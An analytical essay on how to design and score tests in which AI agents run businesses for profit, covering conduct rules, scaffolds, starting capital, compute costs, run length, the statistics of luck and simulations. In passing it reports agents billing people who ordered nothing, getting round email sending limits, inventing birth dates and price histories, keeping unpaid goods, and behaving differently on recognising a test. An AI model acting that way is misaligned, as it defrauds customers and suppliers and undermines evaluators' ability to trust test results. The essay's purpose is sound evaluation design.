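The ban on gambling matters most when the target is a large multiple of the starting capital. Under Suleyman's 2026 wording, an agent could put all $100,000 on a legal bet that pays ten times the stake. If the odds are fair, it has a 10 percent chance of reaching $1 million. If twenty agents do this, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 percent, although none has shown any business skill. Trading can involve skill, but a few months of results are rarely enough to tell skill from luck, so a tester who wants to include trading should score it as a separate test. The ban would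 still allow an agent to sell a tool for finding mispriced bets, as vesper_finch's did.

Disclosing that the agent is an AI will probably reduce sales, because some customers won't want to deal with one. This is acceptable in a comparison between models, since they all face the same disadvantage. It matters more in a comparison with human founders, where the tester should say that disclosure may have lowered the agent's earnings.

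The rule on platform terms also restricts the tester. Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents browsing tools that could get past CAPTCHAs, which would be hard to justify on sites that ban automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues' approach needs the same limit, because a person who solves a CAPTCHA so that an agent can join such a site is helping the agent break the site's terms.

### How to score a breach

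A tester can respond to a breach by subtracting what it earned from the score, disqualifying the agent or reporting the breach separately. Subtraction works when the breach brought in an identifiable sum. If an agent made $1,500 and $400 of it came from banned emails, its score is $1,100. But Qwen's invoices earned nothing, so subtraction would have left its score unchanged.

A fine would cover that case, but an agent, or a developer training one to rank well, may treat the fine as a business expense. Suppose a banned email campaign brings in $600 and the tester catches three such campaigns in ten. A $1,000 fine would cost an average of $300 per campaign, so the campaigns would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $2,000 to remove the incentive.

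Disqualification is a stronger deterrent, but it is too harsh for small mistakes. One email to the wrong person could void a three-month run, and readers would never learn what the agent had earned. Stopping a misbehaving agent without disqualifying it can be worse, because a halt may improve its rank. In Make Me a Million-Bench, an agent halted in the first hour would probably have lost less than Astra and finished first. The tester should log a safety halt and leave the halted run out of the ranking.

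Reporting conduct separately from the ranking preserves the most information. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's part in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports published with new models), describes how the company tested Claude Mythos Preview in a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2. The agents competed for profit, but the test was meant to find risky behaviour over a long run. Their instructions threatened weak performers with shutdown, so the test examined conduct under pressure. However, most readers will look at the ranking and skip a separate report on conduct.

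The tester should probably publish profit with any improper earnings removed, list the breaches beside it, and disqualify agents only for serious breaches named in advance. Those breaches should include billing people who ordered nothing, a rule that would have disqualified both Qwen and Grok. Gemini 4 Neon's two invented birth dates are a harder case because they did no obvious harm. But ignoring them would again reward lying, so the tester should at least close the accounts involved and remove their earnings from the published profit.

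In a real market, preventing the breach is better still. According to 褚, critics of the first Bottleneck Labs experiment pointed out that nobody had set a limit on emails, a spending threshold or a check on price changes. An email tool that can only answer people who have written first would enforce the outreach rule without relying on the agent's restraint. The tester would learn less about that restraint, but could study it in a simulation. Andon Labs argues that strong automatic monitoring has to be in place before there are large numbers of AI-run businesses, according to technews.

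### Fixing and publishing the scaffold

Even under identical conduct rules, a difference in profit may come from the scaffold instead of the model, and a recent benchmark result shows that the scaffold's effect can be large. Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI's model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI 3, a set of games whose rules the model has to work out. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, the model used a scaffold built specifically for it. This scaffold keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old history, whereas the standard one deletes the reasoning after each move and cuts off old history. With the custom scaffold, one version of the model scored above 96 percent even with its reasoning effort turned off.

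Memory should matter at least as much to an agent that runs a shop for months and has to remember what it promised customers. Faulty tools matter too. In the first Bottleneck Labs experiment, the system for issuing payment cards was broken, websites blocked the browsing tool, and a crash froze the agent for three of its 24 hours. The broken card system wasn't the model's fault, but the crash partly was, because Bottleneck Labs found no sign that the agent had noticed the browser using up the computer's memory.

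GPT 5.6 Sol took part in both experiments and earned nothing in either. But the product, instruction, tools and length changed between them, so we can't tell from these results whether a better scaffold helped it. The seven agents in the second experiment shared one set-up, so the contrast between Qwen's invoices and Muse's inactivity is easier to attribute to the models.

A tester who wants to compare models should use the same scaffold for all of them and not change it until every run has finished, though a shared scaffold can still favour the model it suits best. A tester who wants to find the most that AI can earn, as Kapoor and colleagues do, can let each developer bring its best scaffold, but the ranking then compares combinations of model and scaffold. Running the test both ways would show how much of a model's lead depends on its scaffold.

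In either case the tester should publish the full instructions, the tools and their limits, how the scaffold stores and shortens the agent's history, and the model's settings. Even small details can affect the results. GPT 5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort in the first experiment, and the scaffold regularly sent it the message "continue" to keep it working, according to 褚. Without those messages, an agent might have stopped after an hour, before it sent any spam. Bottleneck Labs also published the step-by-step records of its seven agents, which let outsiders check what each one did and why. Other testers should publish such records too, after removing the names and addresses of strangers the agents contacted.

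## How much starting money to give, and what else counts as a starting resource

Testers have given agents anything from nothing to $100,000. The blog post *the real test of agi* argues for $100. It calls Suleyman's $100,000 version "a portfolio manager test", because an agent with that much money can hire contractors, buy adverts and absorb its mistakes, so "the capital does half the work". But an agent with very little money depends much more on luck.

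### How the sum affects the role of luck

Suppose an agent finds all its customers through online adverts that cost $2 per click. Suppose also that 1.7 percent of the people who click buy something, which is the rate Faisal reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in Make Me a Million-Bench. If the agent spends $100, it gets 50 clicks. Each visitor has a 98.3 percent chance of not buying, so the chance that none of the 50 buys is 0.983^50, or about 42 percent.

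| Money spent on clicks | Clicks | Expected sales | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | 0.85 | 42% |
| $300 | 150 | 2.55 | 8% |
| $1,000 | 500 | 8.5 | 0.02% |

Small sums also make it hard to tell a good agent from a bad one. Suppose a second agent sells to 4 percent of its visitors, roughly the rate Faisal gives for businesses run by people. With $100 each, the worse agent makes at least as many sales as the better one about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent of the time with $1,000 each.

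A tester can work out in advance the minimum sum an agent needs to keep its chance of making no sale below 5 percent. The number of clicks required is about 3 divided by the share of visitors who buy. If 1.7 percent buy, the agent needs about 176 clicks, which cost roughly $350.

The assumed price of $2 per click is realistic. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, and its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so its average click cannot have cost much more than $2.65. Click prices can also change quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that one British homeware retailer's price per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. At the higher price, the same budget buys 37 percent fewer clicks, so two agents that start a week apart with equal sums may not have an equal chance.

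The starting sum also affects how hard the target is. Suleyman's shortest version of the test requires a tenfold return. An agent with $100 needs a profit of $900, which two or three good freelance jobs could earn, while an agent with $100,000 needs $900,000. Testers therefore shouldn't compare multiples between agents that started with very different sums.

### Why more money does not rescue a losing trade

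More capital reduces the effect of luck, but it also lets a bad business lose more. Fable's average sale was about $63. If 1.7 percent of clicks lead to a sale of that size, each click brings in about $1.08 on average. At $2 a click, the agent loses about 92 cents per click before it pays to make or deliver anything. It would lose about $460 on $1,000 of adverts and about $46,000 on $100,000, assuming it could find that many people to click.

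To break even on adverts alone, the agent must pay no more than $1.08 a click, raise its prices or persuade more visitors to buy. If 4 percent of visitors bought at the same average price, each click would bring in $2.54, enough to cover its cost.

Average revenue per sale also differed widely between Fable's businesses. Combining Faisal's revenue figures with the sales that Andon Labs lists for each business gives an average of $169 for the two funeral orders and $79 for the four energy-code reports. The other five sales, four by Santa Picked Up and one by the translation business, brought in about $44 in total. If 1.7 percent of clicks lead to a $9 sale, each click is worth 15 cents, so those businesses could hardly have afforded any adverts.

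At the same 1.7 percent buying rate, the funeral business would have brought in $2.87 a click from $169 orders. It spent about $840 to get two orders, or $420 each, so either its clicks were expensive or its buying rate was far lower. Without a change in its adverts, website or prices, more capital would probably have made its loss larger.

Capital can still help an agent find a better trade by letting it buy more clicks. Fifty clicks are too few to tell whether 1.7 or 4 percent of visitors buy, but 500 usually give a fairly good idea. Capital also lets an agent meet a factory's minimum order. The blogger is right that these are advantages, but they earn nothing unless the agent finds something it can sell for more than it costs.

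### Whether unspent money should count

Make Me a Million-Bench ranked agents by profit, so unspent money counted in their favour. An agent that did nothing would have finished with zero profit and beaten all 15 businesses, including Exhibit Volume, the GPT-6.2 Astra business that lost only $18.

This rule may be sound. If an agent can find no profitable trade in 77 hours, it should keep the money, as an investor would want. But a tester cannot tell from the profit alone whether the agent investigated properly or gave up. Astra spent $65 per business on adverts, which would buy about 32 clicks at $2 each. Even a business that sold to 4 percent of its visitors would have a 27 percent chance of making no sale from 32 clicks, so Astra had little evidence for rejecting any single idea.

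Bottleneck Labs used the opposite rule in its first experiment, telling GPT 5.6 Sol that unspent money would be worthless. This discourages an agent from leaving its money unspent, but it also encourages waste. Critics quoted by 褚 compared it to departments using up their budgets to avoid losing the money next year.

Suppose an agent has $300 left on the last day, and each $2 click brings in $1.08. If it spends everything on clicks, it can expect to take in about $162. When unspent money is worthless to the agent, it should buy the clicks, but the owner, who could have kept the $300, loses $138.

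A regular charge discourages idleness without this problem. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days, and the simulation ends once it has missed the fee for more than ten consecutive days. An agent that avoids a bad purchase still keeps the money it would have spent. In a real test, the charge could be the rent or subscription fees that the business would have to pay anyway.

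Unspent money should count, and the tester should publish a do-nothing baseline next to the agents' results, showing what the starting resources would have been worth at the end if the agent had done nothing. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the baseline is a profit of $0, and including it in the table would make clear that Astra's first place was not a success. In a longer test, the baseline should include interest. For example, $100,000 in a savings account at 4 percent a year would earn $4,000 in the first year.

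The baseline is especially important when an agent takes over an existing business. GPT 5.6 Sol's app gained five users during its 24-hour run, but some of them might have found it anyway. If the app had already been gaining five users a day, the agent's work added nothing. The tester can estimate the baseline from the weeks before the run, or from a similar business that the agent doesn't work on during the run.

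### Full accounts for seven agents

The Bottleneck Labs report on its seven-agent experiment gives figures for both cash and compute, so we can draw up fuller accounts for it than for most tests.

| Item | All seven agents |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $2,100.00 |
| Revenue | $0 |
| Cash at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Loss in cash | $359.80 |
| Compute cost | About $2,800 |
| Loss including compute | About $3,160 |
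| Computers, set-up work and staff time | Not included |

The agents lost 17 percent of their starting cash. Compute cost about another $400 per agent, more than the $300 each started with, which brought the total loss to about one and a half times the starting money. If the agents had paid for compute from their own accounts at an even rate, the average agent would have run out of money after about 54 of the 72 hours, even if it had bought nothing else.

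Bottleneck Labs was right not to count the $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself as revenue, since a business can't earn money by buying from itself.

The company's earlier experiment with one agent shows how much a reported loss depends on what the tester includes. The agent's cash fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline. The other $347.50 did not come out of the agent's accounts and was presumably mostly spent on compute. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who compares the $447 with a cash-only loss from another test will draw the wrong conclusion.

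### Whether to charge for compute

The main argument for charging agents for compute is that a real business has to pay for its model. If compute is free, an agent can use $50 of model time to earn $10 and still improve its score. It also has no reason to avoid waste, such as the constant checking for Apple's reply in the app-publishing experiment by Kapoor and colleagues.

Charging agents for compute can also change which model looks best. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* that Fable scored 73.3 percent on 200 visual office tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9 percent, but Fable cost six times as much. Google treats the gap as noise in its report. If two agents each earned $1,000 before compute costs, and one used $100 of model time and the other $600, the first would keep $900 and the second $400.

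We don't know the compute costs for Make Me a Million-Bench, so we can't tell whether Astra would still have come first if they had been counted. Astra lost $566 less than Fable in total, so Fable would have won if Astra's compute had cost over $566 more than Fable's.

The argument against charging agents for compute is that its price can change while the agent's ability stays the same. Suppose an agent makes $2,000 before compute and uses $2,800 of model time, for a loss of $800. If the developer halves its prices the next month, the same run would show a profit of $600. A developer testing its own model may also pay much less than an outside tester, and discounts for repeated text can cut the bill further.

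Charging can also affect how the agent behaves. An agent that pays for every minute of thought may think too little before it signs a contract. A business owner who would face the same bill would find that useful to know, but it could make the test understate the most an agent can do, if that is what the tester wants to find.

The best solution is to publish profit both before and after compute, along with the amount of text the model processed, the prices used and the date. Readers can then redo the calculation when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers report costs and, where possible, the success rate per dollar. In their survey of similar experiments, costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relationship to task difficulty, so readers can't guess the cost from a description of the test.

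In a simulation, it makes more sense to show the cost of running the model separately, because the agent can't pay a real bill with simulated money. A model produces an average of 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in one run of Vending-Bench 2, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Andon Labs plots each model's score against its cost per run, using the developers' list prices without discounts for repeated text.

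If a tester charges the agent for compute, the agent should be able to see the running total. Otherwise the tester is scoring the agent on a cost it could not control.

### Set-up work, existing products and old accounts

Some starting resources have no obvious price, so testers tend to leave them out of the accounts. Set-up work is the simplest to include, because testers can record the hours. Kapoor and colleagues spent eight hours on set-up. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $400, which is more than the $350 that GPT 5.6 Sol had to spend in its 24-hour run.

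It is less clear whether to subtract this cost from the profit. If a tester spends 40 hours preparing a system for one agent, the set-up costs $2,000 at the same wage. If 100 agents later use the same system, it costs $20 per agent. The tester should publish the hours and what the work produced, then show the profit with and without the set-up cost.

An existing product can be worth more than it cost to build. GPT 5.6 Sol's app was simple, and the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment built and submitted a simple app for about $25 in compute. But that agent then had to wait ten days for Apple's approval, so an agent in a 24-hour test could not have replaced an app that was already in the App Store. According to 褚, Bottleneck Labs had also arranged the App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's human checks wouldn't delay the agent.

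For each starting resource, the tester should state how much a newcomer would have to pay for it and how long they would have to wait to get it.

Older accounts are valuable for a similar reason. Email services and marketplaces often place tighter limits on new accounts because spammers open so many of them. In the second Bottleneck Labs experiment, Qwen 3.8 reached the sending limit of its new mailbox, bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. The same model might have got further with the same bad plan if its mailbox had sent ordinary business email for five years. Testers should give every agent new accounts, or at least publish the accounts' ages and limits.

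### Publicity and friendly customers

Publicity can be worth more than the starting capital. Suppose an agent begins with $1,000 and a news article about the test sends 5,000 people to its website. At $2 a click, those visits would have cost $10,000 in advertising. If 1.7 percent of the visitors bought something for $63, the article would bring in about $5,400. Curious readers may buy less often than people who searched for the product, but even a fifth of that amount would exceed the starting capital.

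The tester should distinguish publicity about the experiment from publicity that the agent gets by its own efforts. Qwen persuaded a programmer to recommend its service on X in exchange for a free check of his software. GPT 5.6 Sol emailed Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a patient support group, and he agreed to post about the app on the group's forum. Finding people who will recommend a product is part of running a business, so the agents deserve credit for both, but they would not deserve credit for customers who came because they had read about the experiment.

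Publicity from the test can also make an early result look better than it is. PYMNTS reported in May that business was booming at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, about a month after it opened. By the autumn, it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. An early rush of people who wanted to see a café run by an AI could explain the decline, but there could be other causes.

The easiest precaution is to announce the test only after it has ended. Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench after the 77 hours were over, so news coverage of those results cannot have caused any of the 12 sales. It has since listed all 15 websites on its results page, so if it lets the businesses continue, later sales will be much harder to interpret.

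Customers who know about an experiment may also behave differently from ordinary customers. In Anthropic's office shop, one customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15. The agent didn't accept, but the sale would have earned it about $85, and an ordinary shop would hardly ever get such an offer. Anthropic also reports that its employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, and they talked it into discounts and free items. Such customers can make an agent look better or worse than it would in an ordinary shop.

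An office is also an unusual place to run a shop. The agent sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it for free. To find out how much the setting matters, a tester could have a person run the same shop for a month, although the employees might treat that person more kindly than the agent.

Telling customers that an AI runs the business doesn't cause the same problem. A customer can know that an AI took the order without knowing that the order is part of a test, or caring whether the AI succeeds. The tester should record which buyers work for it, know its staff or heard about the business through coverage of the test, and publish the profit with and without those buyers' purchases. Asking each buyer how they found the business would identify many of them.

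### How to value stock, debts and refunds at the end

When a run ends, some of the business's money is usually tied up in stock, and some of the money in its account belongs to other people. Vending simulations treat unsold stock differently. Andon Labs' original *Vending-Bench* (2025) includes the bank balance, cash in the machine and unsold products at wholesale price in the score. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance. *AutoVend* (2026), in which agents run 20 simulated machines for 180 days, counts unsold products at cost unless they have expired.

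Suppose an agent ends with $600 in the bank and 400 cans that cost $1 each, 100 of which have expired. It would score $600 under the Vending-Bench 2 rule, $900 under the *AutoVend* rule and, if the tester counted every can, $1,000 under the original rule.

Counting only the bank balance is simple, and Andon Labs chose it partly so that agents would know exactly what to aim for. But it encourages an agent to stop ordering and sell all its stock before the deadline, even if a healthy business would restock. Counting unsold stock at its purchase price removes that incentive but hides bad purchases. An agent that spent its last $500 on goods nobody wants would appear to have lost nothing.

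Accountants usually value stock at its cost or at what it would sell for after selling expenses, whichever is lower. This rule suits a real test well. If the agent paid $5 for a mug that would now bring in $3 after expenses, it counts as $3. To avoid arguing about the price, the tester can get a quote from a liquidator or sell the stock.

The tester should subtract everything the business owes, including wages, taxes and adverts that have run but not been billed. The tester should also subtract any money customers have paid for goods the agent has not delivered, or just the cost of completing those orders if the business is certain to complete them.

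An unpaid invoice should count toward profit only if the customer placed the order, the agent delivered it and the customer pays within a fixed period after the run, such as 30 days. Counting the seven agents' $12,431 in unsolicited invoices as money owed would have turned their $360 cash loss into a profit of about $12,071.

Refunds can arrive after the run too. If both of Fable's funeral customers had got their money back after the results came out, its average loss would have risen from $203 to about $270, and it would have dropped from second place to third. The tester should publish a provisional result and correct it when the refund period ends. Until then, the tester can set aside money based on earlier refunds. If customers have returned 6 percent of purchases so far and the agent made $5,000 in sales during the last two weeks, the tester would set aside $300. Customers can dispute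 card payments for longer, so the result may still need a late correction.

An invented set of accounts shows how much all this can matter. The agent began with $1,000 and ended with $1,900 in the bank.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bank balance | $1,900 |
| 60 mugs that cost $5 each but would fetch $3 | +$180 |
| Invoices for delivered orders, paid within 30 days | +$150 |
| Unpaid supplier's bill | −$400 |
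| Adverts not yet billed | −$120 |
| Orders paid for but not delivered | −$210 |
| Likely refunds | −$100 |
| Closing value | $1,400 |
| Profit after subtracting the $1,000 starting capital | $400 |
| Profit after $250 of compute | $150 |
| Result after eight hours of set-up at $50 an hour | −$250 |

The agent made money from its customers, but whoever paid for the whole experiment lost $250. A tester who looked only at the bank balance would report a profit of $900.

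## How long to run the test, and how many times

The result also depends on when the tester closes the books. In his 2023 column, Suleyman asked for a result in "a few months", which could describe tests of very different difficulty. To turn $100,000 into $1 million in n months at a constant monthly growth rate g, the agent needs (1 + g)^n = 10, so g = 10^(1/n) − 1.

| Time allowed | Growth needed per month | Complete 60-day batches | Gain needed per batch |
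|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 115% | 1 | 900% |
| 6 months | 47% | 3 | 115% |
| 12 months | 21% | 6 | 47% |
| 24 months | 10% | 12 | 21% |

The last two columns are for an agent that needs 60 days to order, receive and sell a batch of goods, and then puts all its money into the next batch. In three months it can finish only one batch, which would have to bring in ten times what it cost. A short deadline also favours businesses that don't have to wait for a factory, such as selling written reports.

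With compound growth, most of the money comes late. If its money grows 115 percent a month, the agent has about $215,000 after one month and $464,000 after two, so it makes more than half of its final sum in the third. At that rate, an extra two weeks would turn $700,000 into just over $1 million. The tester therefore has to set the end date before seeing how the agent is doing.

### What a short run misses

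Some businesses lose money on a customer's first order and recover it later. Suppose an agent spends $40 on adverts to win a coffee subscriber who brings in $15 a month after the cost of the coffee. The agent has lost $25 on that subscriber after one month but has made $5 after three. A test that lasts 77 hours, like Make Me a Million-Bench, would record only the loss. A short run can also make an agent look more profitable than it is, because the run may end before customers ask for refunds or a supplier fails to deliver.

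*CEO-Bench*, a simulation by Princeton University researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), suggests how much a test's length can matter. Agents ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and three models finished their best runs with more than that. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model finished above its starting cash. They concluded that the models are weak even at short-term goals, but 50 days may also be too short for spending on development and adverts to pay off. One way to check would be to take a simple program that makes money over 500 days and run it for 50. If it also lost money, the deadline would be the likelier explanation.

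Early results from real businesses have been misleading in both directions. PYMNTS reported a boom in the first two weeks of Andon Labs' Stockholm café, but the boom later faded. The shop in Anthropic's office lost money in its first month, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". Anthropic had changed the models and tools by then, so the same agent had not run the shop throughout. A tester who wants to run the same agent for a year has to avoid upgrading it, even though much better models will probably come out during that time.

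The length of a run can also overstate how much an agent worked. Bottleneck Labs found that almost all of its seven agents chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours. Testers should publish each agent's active hours next to the length of the run.

### When the clock should stop

The clock should keep running while the agent waits for other people. App Store approval took ten days in the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, and a human founder would also have had to wait. An agent that uses the wait to prepare its adverts should benefit from doing so. A test of a business that depends on outside approval has to be long enough to include the wait.

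If equipment that the tester supplied fails, however, the tester can add the lost hours to the end of the run. It can't pause the business during the outage, because customers still expect replies and rent still falls due. If Bottleneck Labs had blamed its own equipment for the crash that stopped its first agent for three of its 24 hours, it could have extended the run to 27. The tester should write this rule before the test, or it will be tempted to look for an outage to justify extra time when the agent is just short of the target.

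The tester must also decide whether the agent has to hold $1 million on the last day or only reach it at some point. In *CEO-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million in the middle of a run, but two of its three runs ended in bankruptcy and the third ended with about $33,000. The final value should count, because an owner who received $33,000 would probably not consider the run a success. An agent that reaches the target early can protect its result by selling its stock, paying its debts and closing the business.

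The agent should stop selling at the deadline, but later refunds should still count against its score. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by ignoring complaints during the last week. The tester's staff can pay valid refunds from the agent's account after the deadline, when doing so can no longer influence the agent's decisions.

### How often luck alone would succeed

An agent with no business skill can still multiply its money by ten through luck, but the chance is limited. Suppose the agent can't borrow and every deal is fair, meaning that on average it returns exactly what it costs. The agent starts with $100,000 and stops if it reaches $1 million, which happens with probability p. If it doesn't reach $1 million, it can't end with less than zero, so its average final sum is at least p × $1,000,000. Since the deals are fair, that average can't exceed $100,000, so p is at most one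 in ten.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In its general form, given by Wang, Koolen and Ramdas (2024) in *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining*, the chance of ever reaching 1/α times the stake is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1. The bound also holds when the odds are worse than fair. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains that a cleverer betting strategy doesn't raise this limit, because in a fair game no strategy has an expected profit at any step.

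A gambler can reach the limit with one fair bet that pays ten times the stake. An agent that bets $1,000 at a time on fair coin tosses until it has $1 million or nothing has the same chance of success, but needs 90,000 tosses on average. With a deadline of a few months, an agent that makes only a few bets a day would have to bet much larger sums, so a short deadline pushes an unskilled agent towards large gambles.

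Success in a single run that the tester announced in advance is thus only moderate evidence of skill. Researchers often want a result that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which under this bound would require a twentyfold gain.

One time in ten is a maximum, and an unskilled agent that sells desk lamps instead of gambling would probably succeed much less often. The bound may also not hold for deals that are better than fair without any skill, such as buying shares, which tend to rise over time. In a test that lasts years, the tester could therefore require ten times what an ordinary share fund would have returned.

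### Why testers must declare every attempt

Repeated attempts quickly weaken the evidence. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The last column below shows how high the tester must set the target to keep the overall chance of a lucky success at 10 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one lucky success | Gain to require of each attempt |
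|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times the stake |
| 2 | 19% | 19.5 times |
| 5 | 41% | 48 times |
| 10 | 65% | 95 times |

A tester who makes ten attempts at $100,000 each has spent $1 million. If one attempt reaches $1 million and the rest lose everything, the tester has only broken even. But a press release about the one success would look the same as if the other nine had never happened.

Refilling a bankrupt agent's account has the same effect. Wang and colleagues studied bettors who can borrow. In one of their methods, a bettor who loses everything and borrows to start again has to discard all earlier evidence. A tester who gives a bankrupt agent another $100,000 has also begun a second attempt. Wang and colleagues also show that if the target depends only on how much the bettor owes, it has to be higher from the start, even for a bettor who never borrows. So a tester who was ready to refill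 the account should report that, even if the agent succeeded with its first stake.

Testers should therefore announce the number of attempts, the stake, the dates and the definition of success before the first run, and publish every result. These steps don't solve the problem of many separate testers. If 100 hobbyists each make one attempt and only the winner posts about it, readers will see a success even if no agent has any skill. The best response to a surprising success is to announce and carry out a second run under the same rules. Luck would produce two successes in two announced runs at most 1 percent of the time.

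### What a few failures can show

A few failures are also weak evidence. If an agent's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for r gives the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failures | Success rate could still be as high as | Total stake at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
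| 1 | 95% | $100,000 |
| 5 | 45% | $500,000 |
| 15 | 18% | $1.5 million |
| 59 | 5% | $5.9 million |

Each model in Make Me a Million-Bench ran five businesses, none of which made a profit, so a model's true chance of making a profit with each business could be as high as 45 percent. If we treat all 15 businesses as comparable runs, the limit falls to 18 percent. But they came from three different models and all traded in the same 77 hours, in what Faisal calls a holiday-skewed market. If that period was unusually bad for small online businesses, it was bad for all 15, and we learn less from them than we would from 15 independent runs. Starting the runs in different months would reduce this problem.

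Five runs are also too few to support the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra's average loss was about $113 smaller than Claude Fable 5.2's. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the individual results that Andon Labs published, is about $88, so the difference could easily be luck.

A tester with $100,000 could stake all of it on one run or divide it into twenty runs of $5,000. The tester would usually learn more from the twenty runs. If none of them made a profit, the tester could put the success rate below about 14 percent, while one failed run would rule out almost nothing. The exception is a task that needs a large sum, such as meeting a factory's minimum order, which $5,000 may not cover.

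### Simulations that repeat the test cheaply

A simulation can cover a year of trading in much less time and risks no real money. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, Andon Labs averages results over five simulated years for each model. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while sales depend on factors such as weather, season and day of the week. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September, with six runs each.

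| Agent | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | 126 |

The human figure is Andon Labs' own estimate, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that sum. All five models in the table far exceeded the tenfold return in Suleyman's shortest version of the test. But one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so an agent that turns $500 into $15,515 couldn't turn $100,000 into $3.1 million with the same machine.

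*CEO-Bench* is a harder simulation. The agent starts with no customers and runs the company through 34 software tools, which it uses to set prices, buy adverts, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records and simulated social media. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. They highlight each model's best run, which hides many of these bankruptcies. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million, but its other two ended in bankruptcy around day 190. If we count those as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, at $12.6 million, but one of its other runs ended in bankruptcy.

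A simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many versions of the program and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. Such a baseline is still useful, because it shows that making a profit in the simulation doesn't take much intelligence once someone has found the right settings.

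All three runs also used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would do in a different market. *CEO Arena* (2026), in which simulated companies compete for 500 days, used three seeds and nine line-ups of competitors, which gave 24 results per agent. A fixed set of rules finished fourth, behind three of the eight models. Even simulated tests aren't always repeated. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tests how models divide a company's resources, ran each model once per scenario and acknowledges that calculating confidence intervals would require repeated runs.

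### What simulations leave out

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for differences between the simulated market and the real one. Chen and colleagues left out legal compliance, security and fundraising, and they reduced the product to a single quality score because they had no reliable way to judge new product ideas. Their agents could also take as many steps as they liked in each simulated week. In a real market, customers would go elsewhere while the agent was thinking. Neither simulation requires the agent to prove its identity to a bank or includes websites that suspend its account.

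Agents can score higher in a simulation because they face no real legal consequences. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to pressure suppliers. A real supplier might sue, or at least stop delivering. Suppliers played by a language model can also reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe, a criticism Chen and colleagues make of the Vending-Bench simulations.

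Agents may also behave differently when they realise that nothing is real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the test and became too suspicious. It remembered details from the published paper, including that every product had a set price sensitivity. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. In Make Me a Million-Bench, which had real customers, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales.

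A sensible plan is to use simulations to measure how much an agent's results vary from run to run, then use that figure to decide how many real runs to pay for. Simulations alone can't show that an agent makes money from real customers.

### Comparing agents with human teams

An agent that fails to turn $100,000 into $1 million in six months could still be better than most founders, so we learn little from the failure unless we know how often people succeed. Petersson told Fortune that he doesn't think humans could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office, but without people running the same shop, this is only his opinion. Faisal cites a typical human buying rate of about 4 percent, but that also comes from other businesses, which had different products and more time to improve their adverts.

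Estimates of human performance vary widely. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives the human baseline in the original Vending-Bench as $844, while the estimate for its successor is $63,000, about 75 times higher. The two versions have different rules, but a gap this large suggests that the human figure depends heavily on whether it comes from someone playing the game or from an expert's calculation of what a strong player could achieve.

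A better comparison would recruit human teams, give them the same stake, deadline, conduct rules and set-up accounts as the agents, and start them on the same day. The teams should not use their own savings, customer lists or friends. They should get a share of the profit so they have a reason to try. The tester should choose people whose business experience is known, because beating office workers who have never sold anything is a different achievement from beating experienced shopkeepers.

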